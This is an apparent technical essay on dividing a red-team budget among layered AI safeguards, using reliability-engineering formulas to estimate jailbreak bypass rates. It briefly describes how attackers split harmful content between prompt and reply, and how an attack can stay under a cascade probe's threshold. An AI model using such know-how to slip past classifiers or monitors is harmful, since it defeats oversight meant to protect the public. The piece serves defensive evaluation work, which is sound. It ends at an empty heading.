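# Dividing a fixed red-team budget among layered AI safeguards to estimate how often attacks get through

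## How do layered safeguards combine into one probability of bypass?

Companies that offer large AI models to the public use filters, refusal training and monitoring systems to try to keep the models from helping with, say, making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Some users try to get that help anyway with jailbreaks, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Every safeguard now in use has flaws, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, developers respond by using several at once. Engineers call this defence-in-depth and usually picture it as a row of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice has holes and an attack gets through only where the holes line up.

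A developer with layered safeguards would like to know how often an attack gets through all of them, but this is hard to find out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Measuring it requires test attacks, which take money and skilled people's time. Reliability engineers, who predict how often machines and structures fail, have long worked on the similar problem of how precisely they can know a whole system's reliability after a limited number of tests on its parts. They start from a diagram of how the parts combine. That diagram is easy to get wrong for AI safeguards, and a wrong diagram can change the result by a factor of a thousand or more.

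### Attempts, bypass rates and the budget

A safeguard stack is the set of safeguards around one model, and each safeguard is a layer. An input filter reads the user's message before the model does. The model itself is trained to refuse certain requests. An output classifier reads the reply, and a monitor may watch longer stretches of activity. Many of these layers are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into harmful and harmless. Classifiers differ in what happens when they fire. For example, when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, the system re-routes the request to Opus 5 instead of ending the conversation. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a capable model that cannot give a malicious user as much help with biology.

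Red-teaming is attacking one's own system to find its weak points. An attempt is one test attack, sent at either a single layer or the whole stack, and scored as stopped or passed. The red-team budget is the number of attempts a developer can make. "The user received a reply" would be a poor definition of a pass, because a request that ends up with Opus 5 still gets an answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's paper on its jailbreak defences, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted a reply as a success for the attacker only if it earned at least half the score that a model without safeguards would earn on the same question.

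A layer bypass rate is the probability that an attempt drawn from a specified set of attacks passes a particular layer. The rate depends on the set, because a filter that stops nearly every jailbreak copied from the internet may stop few new ones written by an expert. The stack bypass probability is the probability that an attempt passes every layer that could have stopped it.

Nobody observes these probabilities directly. A red team sends $n$ attempts at a layer, sees $k$ of them pass, and takes $k/n$ as its estimate of the true rate $p$. Another $n$ attempts would give a slightly different figure, and the standard deviation of the estimate describes the size of that scatter. For rare events it helps to divide the standard deviation by the true rate, which gives the relative standard error:

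$$\text{relative standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}$$

The fewer attacks a layer lets through, the more attempts it takes to estimate its bypass rate with the same relative precision. If a layer lets through one attack in ten, an estimate from 100 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.03 and a relative standard error of 0.3, so it typically misses by about 30% of the true rate. If a layer lets through one in a hundred, the standard deviation from 100 attempts falls to about 0.01, but the relative standard error rises to about 1, so the typical error is as large as the rate itself. Bringing the relative standard error back down to 0.3 would take 1,100 attempts.

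The more effective a stack is, the more tests it takes to estimate its bypass rate, which makes testing layers one at a time attractive. If a stack lets through one attack in a thousand, then 1,000 end-to-end tests, meaning attacks run against the full stack and scored only on the final outcome, will produce one success on average. Each layer may fail ten or a hundred times as often, which gives a developer enough failures to count. The developer can measure each layer's failure rate separately, then combine the rates using a formula that depends on how the layers are connected.

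### Series and parallel

Reliability engineering has two basic arrangements of parts. Parts are in series if the system fails when any one of them fails, as a chain does when one link breaks. Parts are in parallel if the system fails only when all of them fail, as with a load hung from several chains, each able to hold it alone.

Write $F_i$ for the probability that part $i$ fails. The engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the rules for both cases, on the assumption that the parts work or fail independently of one another. In a series system one multiplies the probabilities of working, because every part has to work:

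$$F_{\text{series}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - F_i)$$

In a parallel system one multiplies the probabilities of failing:

$$F_{\text{parallel}} = \prod_i F_i$$

Adding a backup therefore makes a parallel system less likely to fail, whereas adding a link makes a chain more likely to break, so a long chain of good links can be less reliable than its worst link.

The handbook also describes an intermediate arrangement, "r out of n", in which the system works as long as at least $r$ of its $n$ parts work. Parallel is the special case $r = 1$ and series is $r = n$. A developer can combine safeguards in any of these ways, and the choice can greatly change the probability of bypass. Suppose a developer has three independent classifiers, each of which misses one attack in ten. If a single flag is enough to block a reply, an attack passes with probability 0.001. If the system blocks only when at least two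 classifiers flag the reply, the probability is 0.028. If all three must flag it, the probability is 0.271.

### Why filters in a row are a parallel system

In reliability terms, a safeguard stack is a parallel system. It fails only if every layer fails, because any one layer can stop the attack. The term can be confusing because a message passes through the layers in sequence, from the input filter to the model to the output classifier, which in everyday language would be called "series".

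Flood defenses are a good comparison for layered safeguards. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a textbook chapter for civil engineers, describes a ring of dike segments around an area of low land. The segments are in series because a breach in any one floods the land. If engineers build a second ring inside the first, the two rings are in parallel because the land stays dry as long as either holds, even though water must pass the outer ring before it reaches the inner one. The classification depends only on which combinations of failures cause a flood, not on the order in which water meets the dikes.

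Medicine adds to the confusion by using these terms differently. Doctors call testing serial when one test comes before another and parallel when every patient gets both. Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, shows that a clinic that gives everyone both tests may call a patient positive if either test is positive or only if both are. Parallel testing in the medical sense can therefore match either of the engineers' arrangements. Similarly, two AI classifiers that run at the same time may be in series or in parallel in the engineering sense, depending on whether either can block the attack alone.

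If an attack must get past every layer and the layers fail independently, the probability of bypassing the whole stack is the product of the layers' bypass rates. We call this the product estimate when the rates are measured separately. Designers of layered AI defences already reason this way. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, multiplies the bypass probabilities of the layers that an attack escalating gradually over many turns would face. Its sensitivity analysis gives 0.045 percent under full independence, which the paper labels an idealized best case. The inputs are estimates based on the literature, and no red team has checked the result against the assembled defence.

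Multiplying miss rates quickly gives a very small number, which is why layering is appealing and also why the result deserves suspicion. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The ten together fail with probability 0.0000000001 if they are independent, but with probability 0.1 if they always fail together. Independence here means that an attempt that passes one layer is no more or less likely to pass another. *SAGE* (2026) states formally that without independence, the miss rates alone guarantee only that the stack is no worse than its best single layer.

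### Routes to the model are in series

Users can reach most models by more than one route, such as a chat window, a file upload, or a programming interface, and each route can have its own layers of safeguards. An attacker needs only one open route, so every route must hold to keep attackers out altogether. This makes the routes a series system, like the segments of a single dike ring.

The whole arrangement is then a series of parallel groups. Benkamra, Terbeche and Tlemcani (2012), in *An allocation scheme for estimating the reliability of a parallel-series system*, study exactly this structure. Their system has $n$ subsystems in series, and subsystem $j$ contains $n_j$ components in parallel. If $R_{ij}$ is the reliability of component $i$ in subsystem $j$, and all components are independent, the reliability of the system is

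$$R = \prod_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n_j}(1 - R_{ij})\Bigr)$$

For safeguards, a subsystem corresponds to a route and a component to a layer. $R_{ij}$ is the probability that the layer stops an attempt, so $1 - R_{ij}$ is its layer bypass rate. The inner product is the probability that an attempt on route $j$ passes every layer on that route. If an attacker sends one attempt down each route, the probability that at least one gets through is $1 - R$.

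Benkamra and colleagues estimate $R$ by testing individual components, without testing the assembled system. They replace each unknown $R_{ij}$ in the formula with the share of tested units of that component that worked. The total number of tests is fixed in advance, and their method aims to divide those tests well among the components.

Engineers use the names for these systems inconsistently. Benkamra and colleagues call a series of parallel groups "parallel-series" and use "series-parallel" for the reverse, series groups arranged in parallel, to which their results carry over. Other engineers swap the two terms. Course notes from Auburn University, for example, use "series-parallel" for low-level redundancy, where each part has its own backup, which makes the system a series of parallel groups. Because the names vary, a system's diagram is a safer guide to which arrangement is meant.

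The formula above takes the defender's side, so a component "works" when it stops an attack. The attacker must get past every layer on a route, which is a series condition, but needs only one route to succeed, which is a parallel condition. The same stack is therefore a series of parallel groups to the defender and a parallel set of chains to the attacker. Both descriptions give the same probability, but switching between them partway through a calculation is a common source of mistakes with safeguards. "Series" and "parallel" will always refer here to the defender's side.

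### Chains in which every step has to work

Some safeguards form chains in the reliability sense. The clearest case is a monitor whose output is an alert. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, has a monitor that watches asynchronously for misalignment (conduct that departs from what the model's developers or users intended) and triggers alerts when necessary. Because the monitoring is asynchronous, the model keeps running while the monitor checks its conduct, so an alert by itself stops nothing. For the safeguard to work, the monitor has to flag the event, the alert has to reach someone or something able to respond, and the response has to come in time.

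Suppose a monitor flags 99 percent of attacks, 95 percent of its alerts arrive where they should, and 90 percent of those lead to timely action. The safeguard stops an attack only if all three steps succeed, which has probability 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.846, so its bypass rate is about 0.154. Using the monitor's miss rate of 0.01 as the safeguard's bypass rate would give an estimate too low by a factor of about fifteen. Treating the three steps as separate layers and multiplying their failure rates would give 0.00005, which is too low by a factor of about 3,000.

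One safeguard often contains both parallel and series parts. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a computer network with several detectors, such as an intrusion alarm on the network and another on each machine. An attack counts as detected if any detector flags it, so the miss rates multiply. The model also includes a human analyst, who can review only a limited number of alerts per hour and recognises only some of the real attacks among them. The detectors are in parallel, and the analyst is in series with the group. If three independent detectors each miss one attack in ten, together they flag 99.9 percent of attacks. But if the analyst has time for half of the alerts and recognises nine in ten of the attacks reviewed, the system stops only about 45 percent. A fourth detector would add almost nothing, and its false alarms would take up more of the analyst's time.

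A less obvious example is the cascade, a sequence of classifiers. An early stage that uses little compute checks every input and passes only the suspicious ones to a later stage, which is more accurate but uses more compute. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, whereas in a row of ordinary filters it would still have to get past the second filter.

The same contrast appears in medical testing, where *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* gives formulas for two policies. The detection rates multiply when only patients who test positive on the first test get a second, and the miss rates multiply when only those who test negative do. Gass gives an example, again assuming independence, in which one test detects 95 percent of infections and the other detects 80 percent. When the second test goes only to patients who were positive on the first, the combination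 detects 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent. When a positive result on either test is enough, it detects 99 percent. If these tests were safeguards, their combined bypass rate would be 0.24 as a cascade and 0.01 as a pair of filters.

In general, let $m_1$ be the share of attacks that the first stage fails to escalate, and $m_2$ the share of escalated attacks that the second stage clears. The bypass rate of the cascade is

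$$m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2$$

This bypass probability can never fall below $m_1$, however good the second stage becomes. The bypass probability of a row of filters, by contrast, can never exceed that of its best layer. Both bounds hold whether or not the layers fail independently.

People still build cascades to save money and reduce false alarms. In Gass's example, the first test wrongly flags 15 percent of healthy people and the second wrongly flags 1 percent. If either test alone can produce a positive verdict, 1,585 of every 10,000 healthy people get one, compared with 15 if the second test must confirm the first. This difference matters a great deal to a company whose model answers millions of harmless questions a day.

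Designers compensate for the weakness of cascades by making the early stages easy to trigger. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) describes a face-detection cascade of fifteen stages, each required to pass at least 99.5 percent of real faces and at most half of everything else. The share of non-faces that pass every stage falls to about 0.00003. But the hit rates multiply too, and 0.995 to the fifteenth power is about 0.93, so the cascade can lose about 7 percent of real faces even though no stage loses more than half a percent.

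### How Constitutional Classifiers++ combines its stages

Anthropic has used both parallel and cascaded classifiers. Its Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, is a commercial-grade cascade. The company's earlier system ran one classifier on inputs and another on outputs in parallel, so either could block an exchange. Attackers got around this by splitting the harmful content between question and answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a case in which they had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so that the reply seemed harmless when classified without the question. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with what prompted it. This worked better but increased the computing power the safeguard needed by half, so Anthropic introduced the cascade to reduce it.

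In the version that Cunningham and colleagues recommend for production, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model is still writing. The probe is a weighted sum over the model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation. The system sends the exchange to an external classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 with extra training for this task, only if the probe's score exceeds a threshold. It then combines the two scores in a weighted sum, with 55 percent of the weight on the probe and 45 percent on the classifier, and refuses if the sum is too high.

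Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99 in 100 escalated exchanges. Because users don't see escalations, the probe can be set to escalate readily, which keeps $m_1$ small. The system needs about 3.5 percent of the computing that the older pair of classifiers used.

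An attack that keeps the probe's score under the threshold throughout the reply never reaches the external classifier. In the reliability diagram, the two stages are therefore in series in this respect, and multiplying their miss rates would badly underestimate the probability of bypass. The second decision also depends on the probe, whose score makes up more than half of the final sum, so an attack that only just triggers the probe enters the second stage with a low score in the larger term. One has to measure $m_2$ on escalated exchanges, with the weighted sum in place, because a test of the external classifier alone would not reveal it.

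Red-teamers found serious holes in the cascade at a lower rate than in the pair it replaced, so none of this makes it a worse safeguard. It does mean that the cascade should be a single block in a larger diagram. Claude is also trained to refuse, and an attack has to get past both its refusals and the classifiers. The refusals are therefore one layer and the whole cascade is another, in parallel. The monitor, its alerts and its human responder should likewise be a single block. A part that cannot stop an attempt without help from another part is a step within a layer, and the layer's bypass rate has to cover all of its steps.

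### Two routes and a thousand tests

The arithmetic from here on uses a small invented stack with two routes and two layers on each, the same layout as the first system that Benkamra and colleagues simulated. On the chat route, an input filter lets through one attack in ten and an output monitor lets through one in a hundred. The monitor blocks replies automatically, without needing an alert or a human response. The upload route is newer and weaker.

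| Route | Layer | Layer bypass rate | Bypass probability of the route, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Input filter | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
| Chat | Output monitor | 0.01 | |
| Upload | First layer | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Upload | Second layer | 0.2 | |

An attacker who sends one attempt down each route gets at least one through with probability 1 − (0.999 × 0.94), or 0.06094. Nearly all of this probability comes from the upload route. Blocking every attack on the chat route would lower it only to 0.06, while halving the bypass rate of either upload layer would lower it to about 0.031.

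If nine in ten attacks arrive by chat and one in ten by upload, the share that succeeds is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.06, or 0.0069. A developer can use this average over traffic to forecast the number of incidents. The series formula instead gives the probability that an attacker who tries every route gets through, which is the quantity the reliability method estimates.

The developer of this stack does not know any of the rates in the table. It has a budget of 1,000 layer tests, each of which sends one attempt at one layer, and it will see only how many attempts pass. If it gives each layer 250 tests, on average 75 and 50 attempts will pass the two upload layers and 25 will pass the input filter, which is enough to estimate those rates well. Only two or three will pass the output monitor on average, and there is an 8 percent chance that none will, which would make the product estimate for the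 whole chat route exactly zero. Testing the monitor more would make that less likely, but it would leave fewer tests for the other layers. Taking tests from the upload layers would give a less precise estimate for the upload route, which accounts for almost all of the 0.06094 probability of bypass.

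## How should tests be divided among layers whose bypass rates are known?

A developer who knew the four bypass rates would have no need to test, but solving this case shows how precise an estimate 1,000 tests can give. It also gives a target for a developer who has to estimate the rates roughly from a pilot, a small first round of tests. The derivation assumes that the layers are independent and that every test of a layer is a fresh draw from the same set of attacks.

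### How the errors combine

On a route with several layers, layer $i$ has bypass rate $p_i$ and receives $M_i$ tests. The product of the bypass rates is $P$, and its estimate $\hat P$ is the product of the observed rates. Each observed rate is correct on average, and because the layers are tested independently, $\hat P$ is too.

The variance of $\hat P$ is the average of its square minus $P^2$. The average square of one observed rate is $p_i^2 + p_i(1-p_i)/M_i$, and for independent estimates these averages multiply. Taking out a factor of $P^2$ then gives

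$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = P^2\left[\prod_i\left(1+\frac{1-p_i}{p_i M_i}\right)-1\right]$$

The same formula holds for any product of independent quantities if each fraction is replaced by the squared relative error of the corresponding quantity. *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products* (Goodman, 1961) gives this general version.

Each fraction in the formula is the square of a layer's relative standard error. It helps to write $a_i = \sqrt{(1-p_i)/p_i}$, which is the relative standard error after a single test. Multiplying out the brackets gives

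$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat P)}{P^2} = \sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{M_i} + \text{products of two or more of these terms}$$

The products matter little once every layer has a reasonable number of tests. On the chat route, with 500 tests per layer, the input filter contributes 0.018 to the sum and the output monitor 0.198, while their product is 0.0036. The layers' squared relative errors therefore add up, to a good approximation.

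### The hardest layer to pass gets the most tests

One more test of layer $i$ lowers its term by about $a_i^2/M_i^2$. If that gain is larger for one layer than for another, moving a test to the first of them improves the estimate. The best division is therefore the one where $a_i/M_i$ is the same everywhere. With $T$ tests in total,

$$M_i = T\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k}$$

Benkamra and colleagues prove this without calculus, using an identity due to Lagrange:

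$$\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{M_i} = \frac{1}{T}\left[\Bigl(\sum_i a_i\Bigr)^2 + \sum_{i<k}\frac{(M_i a_k - M_k a_i)^2}{M_i M_k}\right]$$

The squared sum $(\sum a_i)^2$ does not depend on how the developer divides the tests. The remaining terms form a sum of squares, which is never negative and is zero only when each layer's number of tests is proportional to its $a_i$. The leading part of the squared relative error is therefore at least $(\sum a_i)^2/T$, and the proportional division achieves this minimum.

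On the chat route, $a$ is 3 for the input filter and about 9.95 for the output monitor. If the developer spends all 1,000 tests on this route, the filter gets about 232 and the monitor about 768, and the relative standard error is $12.95/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.41. The monitor's squared error per test is eleven times the filter's, but it gets only 3.3 times as many tests because each additional test helps less than the one before.

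Dropping the products has almost no effect on the error here. Benkamra, Terbeche and Tlemcani (2010), in *Procédures d’échantillonnage efficaces*, solved the two-component case with the product included. Their formula would assign 239 tests to the filter and 761 to the monitor, and the resulting error matches the simpler rule's to three decimal places.

The rule in a reliability text may be for a series system, where the component reliabilities multiply, so the component most likely to fail gets the most tests. Using that rule for the chat route by mistake would swap the two allocations, giving 768 tests to the filter and 232 to the monitor, and would raise the relative standard error to about 0.67.

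### How much an equal split loses

Splitting the chat route's budget equally, with 500 tests for each layer, raises the relative standard error modestly, from 0.41 to 0.46. (Including the products adds less than 0.01 to either figure.) With $k$ layers, an equal split has a leading squared error of $k\sum a_i^2/T$, compared with a minimum of $(\sum a_i)^2/T$. Because every $a_i$ is positive, $(\sum a_i)^2$ is at least $\sum a_i^2$, so an equal split has at most $k$ times the minimum variance and at most $\sqrt{k}$ times the minimum standard error.

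The ratio of variances comes close to that limit only when one layer is far harder to pass than all the others. On the chat route the ratio is 1.29, and the limit is 2. Any unequal split has a higher limit, since some layer gets less than its $1/k$ share, and that layer may be the hardest to pass. A developer with no idea of the rates therefore has good reason to start with the same number of tests at each layer.

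The limit also helps check published claims. Benkamra and colleagues motivate their 2012 paper with four parallel components that work with probability 0.05, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.99. For 100 tests, they compare an equal split with a division into 10, 10, 28 and 52, and report that the equal split has ten times the variance. Their variance formula gives about $1.4\times10^{-6}$ for the equal split and $7.2\times10^{-7}$ for the other, a factor of about two. The 2010 paper gave only the variances' orders of magnitude, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$, so the tenfold difference probably comes from comparing rounded powers of ten.

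All of this is meant to keep the variance small, and a different aim can change the answer. In *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2022) look for the best upper bound on the failure probability after tests with no failures. For this aim, an equal split is always optimal in symmetrical systems.

### When testing layers beats testing the whole stack

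The developer could also send all 1,000 attempts through the assembled chat route. On average one would succeed, and the relative standard error would be 1.0. Matching the 0.41 from layer tests would take about 6,000 end-to-end tests. Layer tests are more precise because they produce more successes to count. With the best division, about 23 attempts pass the filter and about 8 pass the monitor.

The gap between testing each layer and testing end to end widens as layers are added. *CivicShield* assumes bypass rates of 0.30 for a filter that classifies message intent, 0.15 for a component that tracks the conversation across turns, 0.20 for anomaly detection and 0.05 for escalation to humans. If those four layers were independent, the best division of 1,000 tests would be 149, 232, 195 and 424, in that order, with a relative standard error of about 0.33. End-to-end testing would need about 20,000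 tests for the same precision. The true product of the rates may be higher, though, because *CivicShield* justifies the 0.05 by saying that reviewers catch most flagged cases, which describes human review as a step within a layer rather than a separate layer.

Testing layers separately helps much less when the layers are leaky. For two layers with the same bypass rate $p$, layer tests are better, to leading order, only if $p$ is below one third. Above that, enough attacks get through the whole route that the same number of end-to-end tests gives a better estimate. The upload route, with rates of 0.3 and 0.2, is close to the boundary, and about 1,260 end-to-end tests would match 1,000 layer tests.

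For two components in series, by contrast, *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) finds that the whole budget should go to system tests if all tests cost the same. It should all go to component tests only when a system test costs at least as much as testing both components once. A series system fails more often than any of its parts, so system tests produce more failures to learn from.

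These comparisons assume that the system formula is correct, which for the product estimate means assuming that the layers are independent. In a second example from the same 2007 paper, the series formula may be wrong, and a system test costs 30 times as much as a component test. The best plan found for a budget of 2,500 was 83 system tests and 10 component tests, so nearly all the money went to system tests. A developer who doubts that the layers are independent has a similar reason to pay for end-to-end tests, even though they look six times less efficient on the chat route.

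### Leaky routes get more tests

With two routes, the developer wants to estimate $1-R$, the probability that an attacker who tries both gets through at least one. Let $P_j$ be the bypass probability of route $j$, and let $S_j$ be the sum of $a_i$ over its layers. If route $j$ gets $T_j$ tests and divides them well among its layers, it contributes approximately

$$\frac{1}{T_j}\left(\frac{P_j}{1-P_j}\,S_j\right)^2$$

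to the squared relative error of $R$. This has the same form as the sum over layers, so the same argument applies, and the best division between routes is

$$T_j \propto \frac{P_j}{1-P_j}\,S_j$$

For the chat route, the right-hand side is (0.001/0.999) × 12.95, or about 0.013. For the upload route, it is (0.06/0.94) × 3.53, or about 0.225. Out of 1,000 tests, chat therefore gets about 54, with 12 for the input filter and 42 for the output monitor. Upload gets about 946, with 410 and 536 for its two layers. The output monitor's share of the budget falls to about 4 percent, from more than three quarters when chat was the only route.

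The two rules are opposite because the bypass rates of layers multiply, while those of routes nearly add. On a single route, a 50 percent error in any layer's rate puts the product off by 50 percent, so relative errors matter, and they are largest for the layers that are hardest to pass. Across routes, the overall bypass probability is close to the sum of 0.001 for the chat route and 0.06 for the upload route. A 50 percent error on the chat route changes that sum by only 0.0005, but the same relative error on the upload route changes it by 0.03.

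Improving a layer can raise its share of its route's tests while reducing the number of tests it gets. Suppose the developer improves the output monitor so that it lets through one attack in 1,000 instead of one in 100. The monitor's share of the chat route's tests rises from 77 to 91 percent. But attacks now get through the chat route a tenth as often, so the route gets 15 tests instead of 54. The monitor therefore gets about 14 tests, down from 42.

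| Use of 1,000 tests | Relative standard error, chat route alone | Relative standard error, both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer tests, best division | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Layer tests, equal split | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| End-to-end tests, best division between routes | 1.0 | 0.14 |

The last column is the error in the estimate of 0.06094. End-to-end tests give a smaller error here than layer tests split equally, because most of the probability comes from a route that attackers pass fairly often. About 1,400 end-to-end tests would give the same error as 1,000 layer tests split in the best way.

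The factor for the routes is easy to leave out by mistake. *A Batch Sequential Sampling Scheme* (Enaya, Rekab and Tadj, 2010) studies two parallel pairs in series, the same layout as the invented stack. Its variance theorem implies the factor $P_j/(1-P_j)$, but the allocation rule in the following section uses only $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for each component. On the invented stack, that rule would give 786 tests to chat and 214 to upload. The relative standard error would be 0.24, considerably worse than with an equal split.

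The best division also depends on what the developer wants to know. With 12 tests of the filter and 42 of the monitor, there is roughly a three in four chance that at least one of the two layers will let no test attacks through, which makes the estimate for the chat route exactly zero. A zero estimate there hardly affects the estimate of 0.06094, but it would be useless to someone who wants to know whether the chat route is safe. That person should treat chat as a separate problem with its own budget.

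Someone forecasting incidents needs to divide the tests differently again. *First Order Allocation* (Noble, 1991) gives a general rule that covers all these cases. Each quantity should get tests in proportion to the product of its standard deviation per test and how much a small change in it changes the final answer. For a weighted sum, this reduces to Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey sampling. If nine in ten attacks arrive by chat, as in the earlier forecast of 0.0069, Noble's rule gives 355 tests to chat and 645 to upload.

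### Unequal costs and the early history

Some tests cost more than others. An automated filter can process thousands of attempts cheaply, while testing a human reviewer takes up the reviewer's time. If one test of layer $i$ costs $c_i$ and the developer has a fixed sum of money, the same derivation gives

$$M_i \propto \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{c_i}}$$

Quadrupling the cost of testing a layer halves its number of tests relative to the other layers. Suppose that in the *CivicShield* example, a test of human escalation costs 25 units and a test of any other layer costs one. A budget of 1,000 units then pays for about 55, 86 and 72 tests of the three automated layers and 31 of human escalation. Human escalation goes from the most tested layer to the least tested, but testing it still uses more than three quarters of the budget. With several routes, the developer multiplies each layer's $a_i/\sqrt{c_i}$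 by its route's $P_j/(1-P_j)$.

The problem included testing costs from early on. In *Optimal Sampling Schemes for Estimating System Reliability by Testing Components*, Berry (1972) considered components in series, where $c_i$ might be the price of a component that the test destroys. Engineers usually assumed a fixed number of tests for each component, and Berry thought they did so without considering the cost. His Bayesian approach starts from a probability distribution for each unknown reliability and chooses the numbers of tests that minimise the expected squared error plus the cost of testing.

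For two components about which the tester knows equally little, Berry found that the best numbers of tests become proportional to $1/\sqrt{c_i}$ as testing gets cheaper, where $c_i$ is the cost of one test of component $i$. The approximation works well even for small samples. In one example, a test of one component costs four times as much as a test of the other, and the best numbers are 10 and 21, close to the predicted ratio of one to two. Berry also pointed out that parallel systems have the same solution as series systems if working and failing are swapped, so results for series systems carry over to safeguards.

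The rule based on the rates themselves came later, in 1990, when Connie Page, a statistician at Michigan State University, studied how to estimate a product of averages. She proved that the number of observations for each average should be proportional to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which for a bypass rate is $a_i$. Page's result is asymptotic, meaning that the error approaches its smallest possible value as the budget grows. Noble, who wrote *First Order Allocation* as a dissertation under Page, derived the result again as one case of the general rule.

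Page's rule requires knowing the rates that the tests are meant to measure. *A sampling scheme for estimating the reliability of a series system* (Rekab, 1993) addresses this with a sequential scheme that uses the results so far to decide which component to test next. In numerical comparisons for two components, the scheme did much better than an equal split and nearly as well as the best split possible when the reliabilities are known.

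## How does the two-stage design work when the rates are unknown?

The best division of the 1,000 tests depends on the four bypass rates, which the developer does not know. A two-stage design spends a small part of the budget on a pilot to estimate the rates, then divides the remaining tests as if those estimates were correct. Benkamra and colleagues (2012) give such a design for a series of parallel groups. They prove that, with a large enough budget, its precision approaches what a tester who knew the rates could achieve. With 1,000 tests and a layer that stops 99 attacks in 100, the pilot is usually too small for the design to work as published.

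### The steps of the design

On a single route with $T$ tests, the design works as follows.

1. Send $L = [\sqrt{T}]$ attempts at each layer, where the brackets mean rounding down.
2. Estimate each layer's $a_i = \sqrt{(1-p_i)/p_i}$ by putting the bypass rate from the pilot in place of $p_i$.
3. Predict the layer's total number of tests from the rule for known rates, $\hat M_i = [T\,\hat a_i / \sum_k \hat a_k]$.
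4. Raise the prediction to $L$ if it is lower, because the layer has already had $L$ tests. The last layer gets whatever remains.
5. Run the rest of each layer's tests and estimate its bypass rate from all its results, including the pilot.

The square root is only one possible choice for the pilot size. The proof requires the pilot to keep growing with the budget while its share of the budget shrinks towards zero.

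With several routes, the developer must also decide how many tests to give each one, so the design puts one pilot inside another. The developer first follows the steps above for each route with a budget of $L = [\sqrt{T}]$ tests, starting with $[\sqrt{L}]$ attempts per layer. The results give a first estimate of the route's weight in the rule for known rates, $g_j = P_j S_j/(1-P_j)$.

The design divides the $T$ tests among the routes in proportion to their estimated weights. Each route again gets at least $L$ tests, and the last route gets the remainder. The design then repeats the single-route steps on each route with its new budget. On the invented stack with a budget of 1,000, each route first gets 31 tests, starting with 5 per layer.

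The minimum is not applied to the last route on the list, which gets whatever tests remain. If the pilot suggests 985 tests for the upload route and chat comes last, chat gets 15, fewer than the 31 already run on it. The fix is to apply the minimum to every route and take the extra tests from the route with the largest allocation.

### The lower bound and the theorem

However a tester fixes the division in advance, the variance of the estimated system reliability $\hat R$ cannot fall below

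$$Q = \frac{R^2}{T}\Bigl(\sum_j g_j\Bigr)^2$$

For the invented stack with 1,000 tests, the square root of $Q$ is about 0.0071, or 12 percent of the true bypass probability of 0.06094.

Benkamra and colleagues get this bound by applying Lagrange's identity twice. Within each route, the identity gives a minimum variance, as it does when the rates are known, and the products of errors can only increase the variance. The sum of these minimums over the routes has the same form, $\sum_j g_j^2/T_j$, so applying the identity again gives $Q$.

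Their main theorem states that under the two-stage design

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} T\,\bigl(\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) - Q\bigr) = 0$$

$Q$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, so by the theorem the excess over the bound shrinks faster than the bound does. The excess comes from dividing tests poorly within routes or between them, and from the products of errors. As the pilot grows, the estimated rates converge to the true ones by the law of large numbers. The numbers of tests then approach the best proportions, and the squares in Lagrange's identity approach zero. The minimum of $\sqrt{T}$ tests stops mattering because it becomes a negligible share of the budget. The products of errors are of order $1/T^2$, so they approach zero even when multiplied by $T$.

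The theorem doesn't specify how large $T$ has to be. The paper's two simulations offer some evidence, but neither resembles a stack with rare bypasses and a budget of 1,000.

In the first, two pairs of parallel components are connected in series, and the total budget is 20 tests. The last column below uses the rule for known rates, with no minimum.

| Reliabilities, first pair | Reliabilities, second pair | Average tests for the first pair | Rule for known rates |
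|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.11 | 0.9, 0.99 | 16 | 19.9 |
| 0.5, 0.55 | 0.51, 0.6 | 11 | 10.6 |
| 0.9, 0.99 | 0.1, 0.11 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3 | 12 | 12.5 |

In all four cases, the design found the best division among those that give each pair at least four tests. In the first and third cases, that minimum determines the division. The pilot in those two cases has only two tests per component, and two tests of a component with reliability 0.99 show no failure 98 percent of the time, which makes $\hat a_i$ infinite. Benkamra and colleagues do not say how their simulation handled such pilots.

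The second simulation uses four groups in series, with 2, 3, 4 and 5 parallel components, and raises the budget from 100 to 10,000 in steps of 100. The excess $T(\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) - Q)$ falls as the theorem predicts. But for budgets of 100, 200 and 300, the nested pilot needs more tests than the largest group gets. With a budget of 100, each group gets 10 tests, but the largest needs 15 to try each of its five components three times. A developer with five layers on one route would have the same problem.

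### A pilot of 31 attempts

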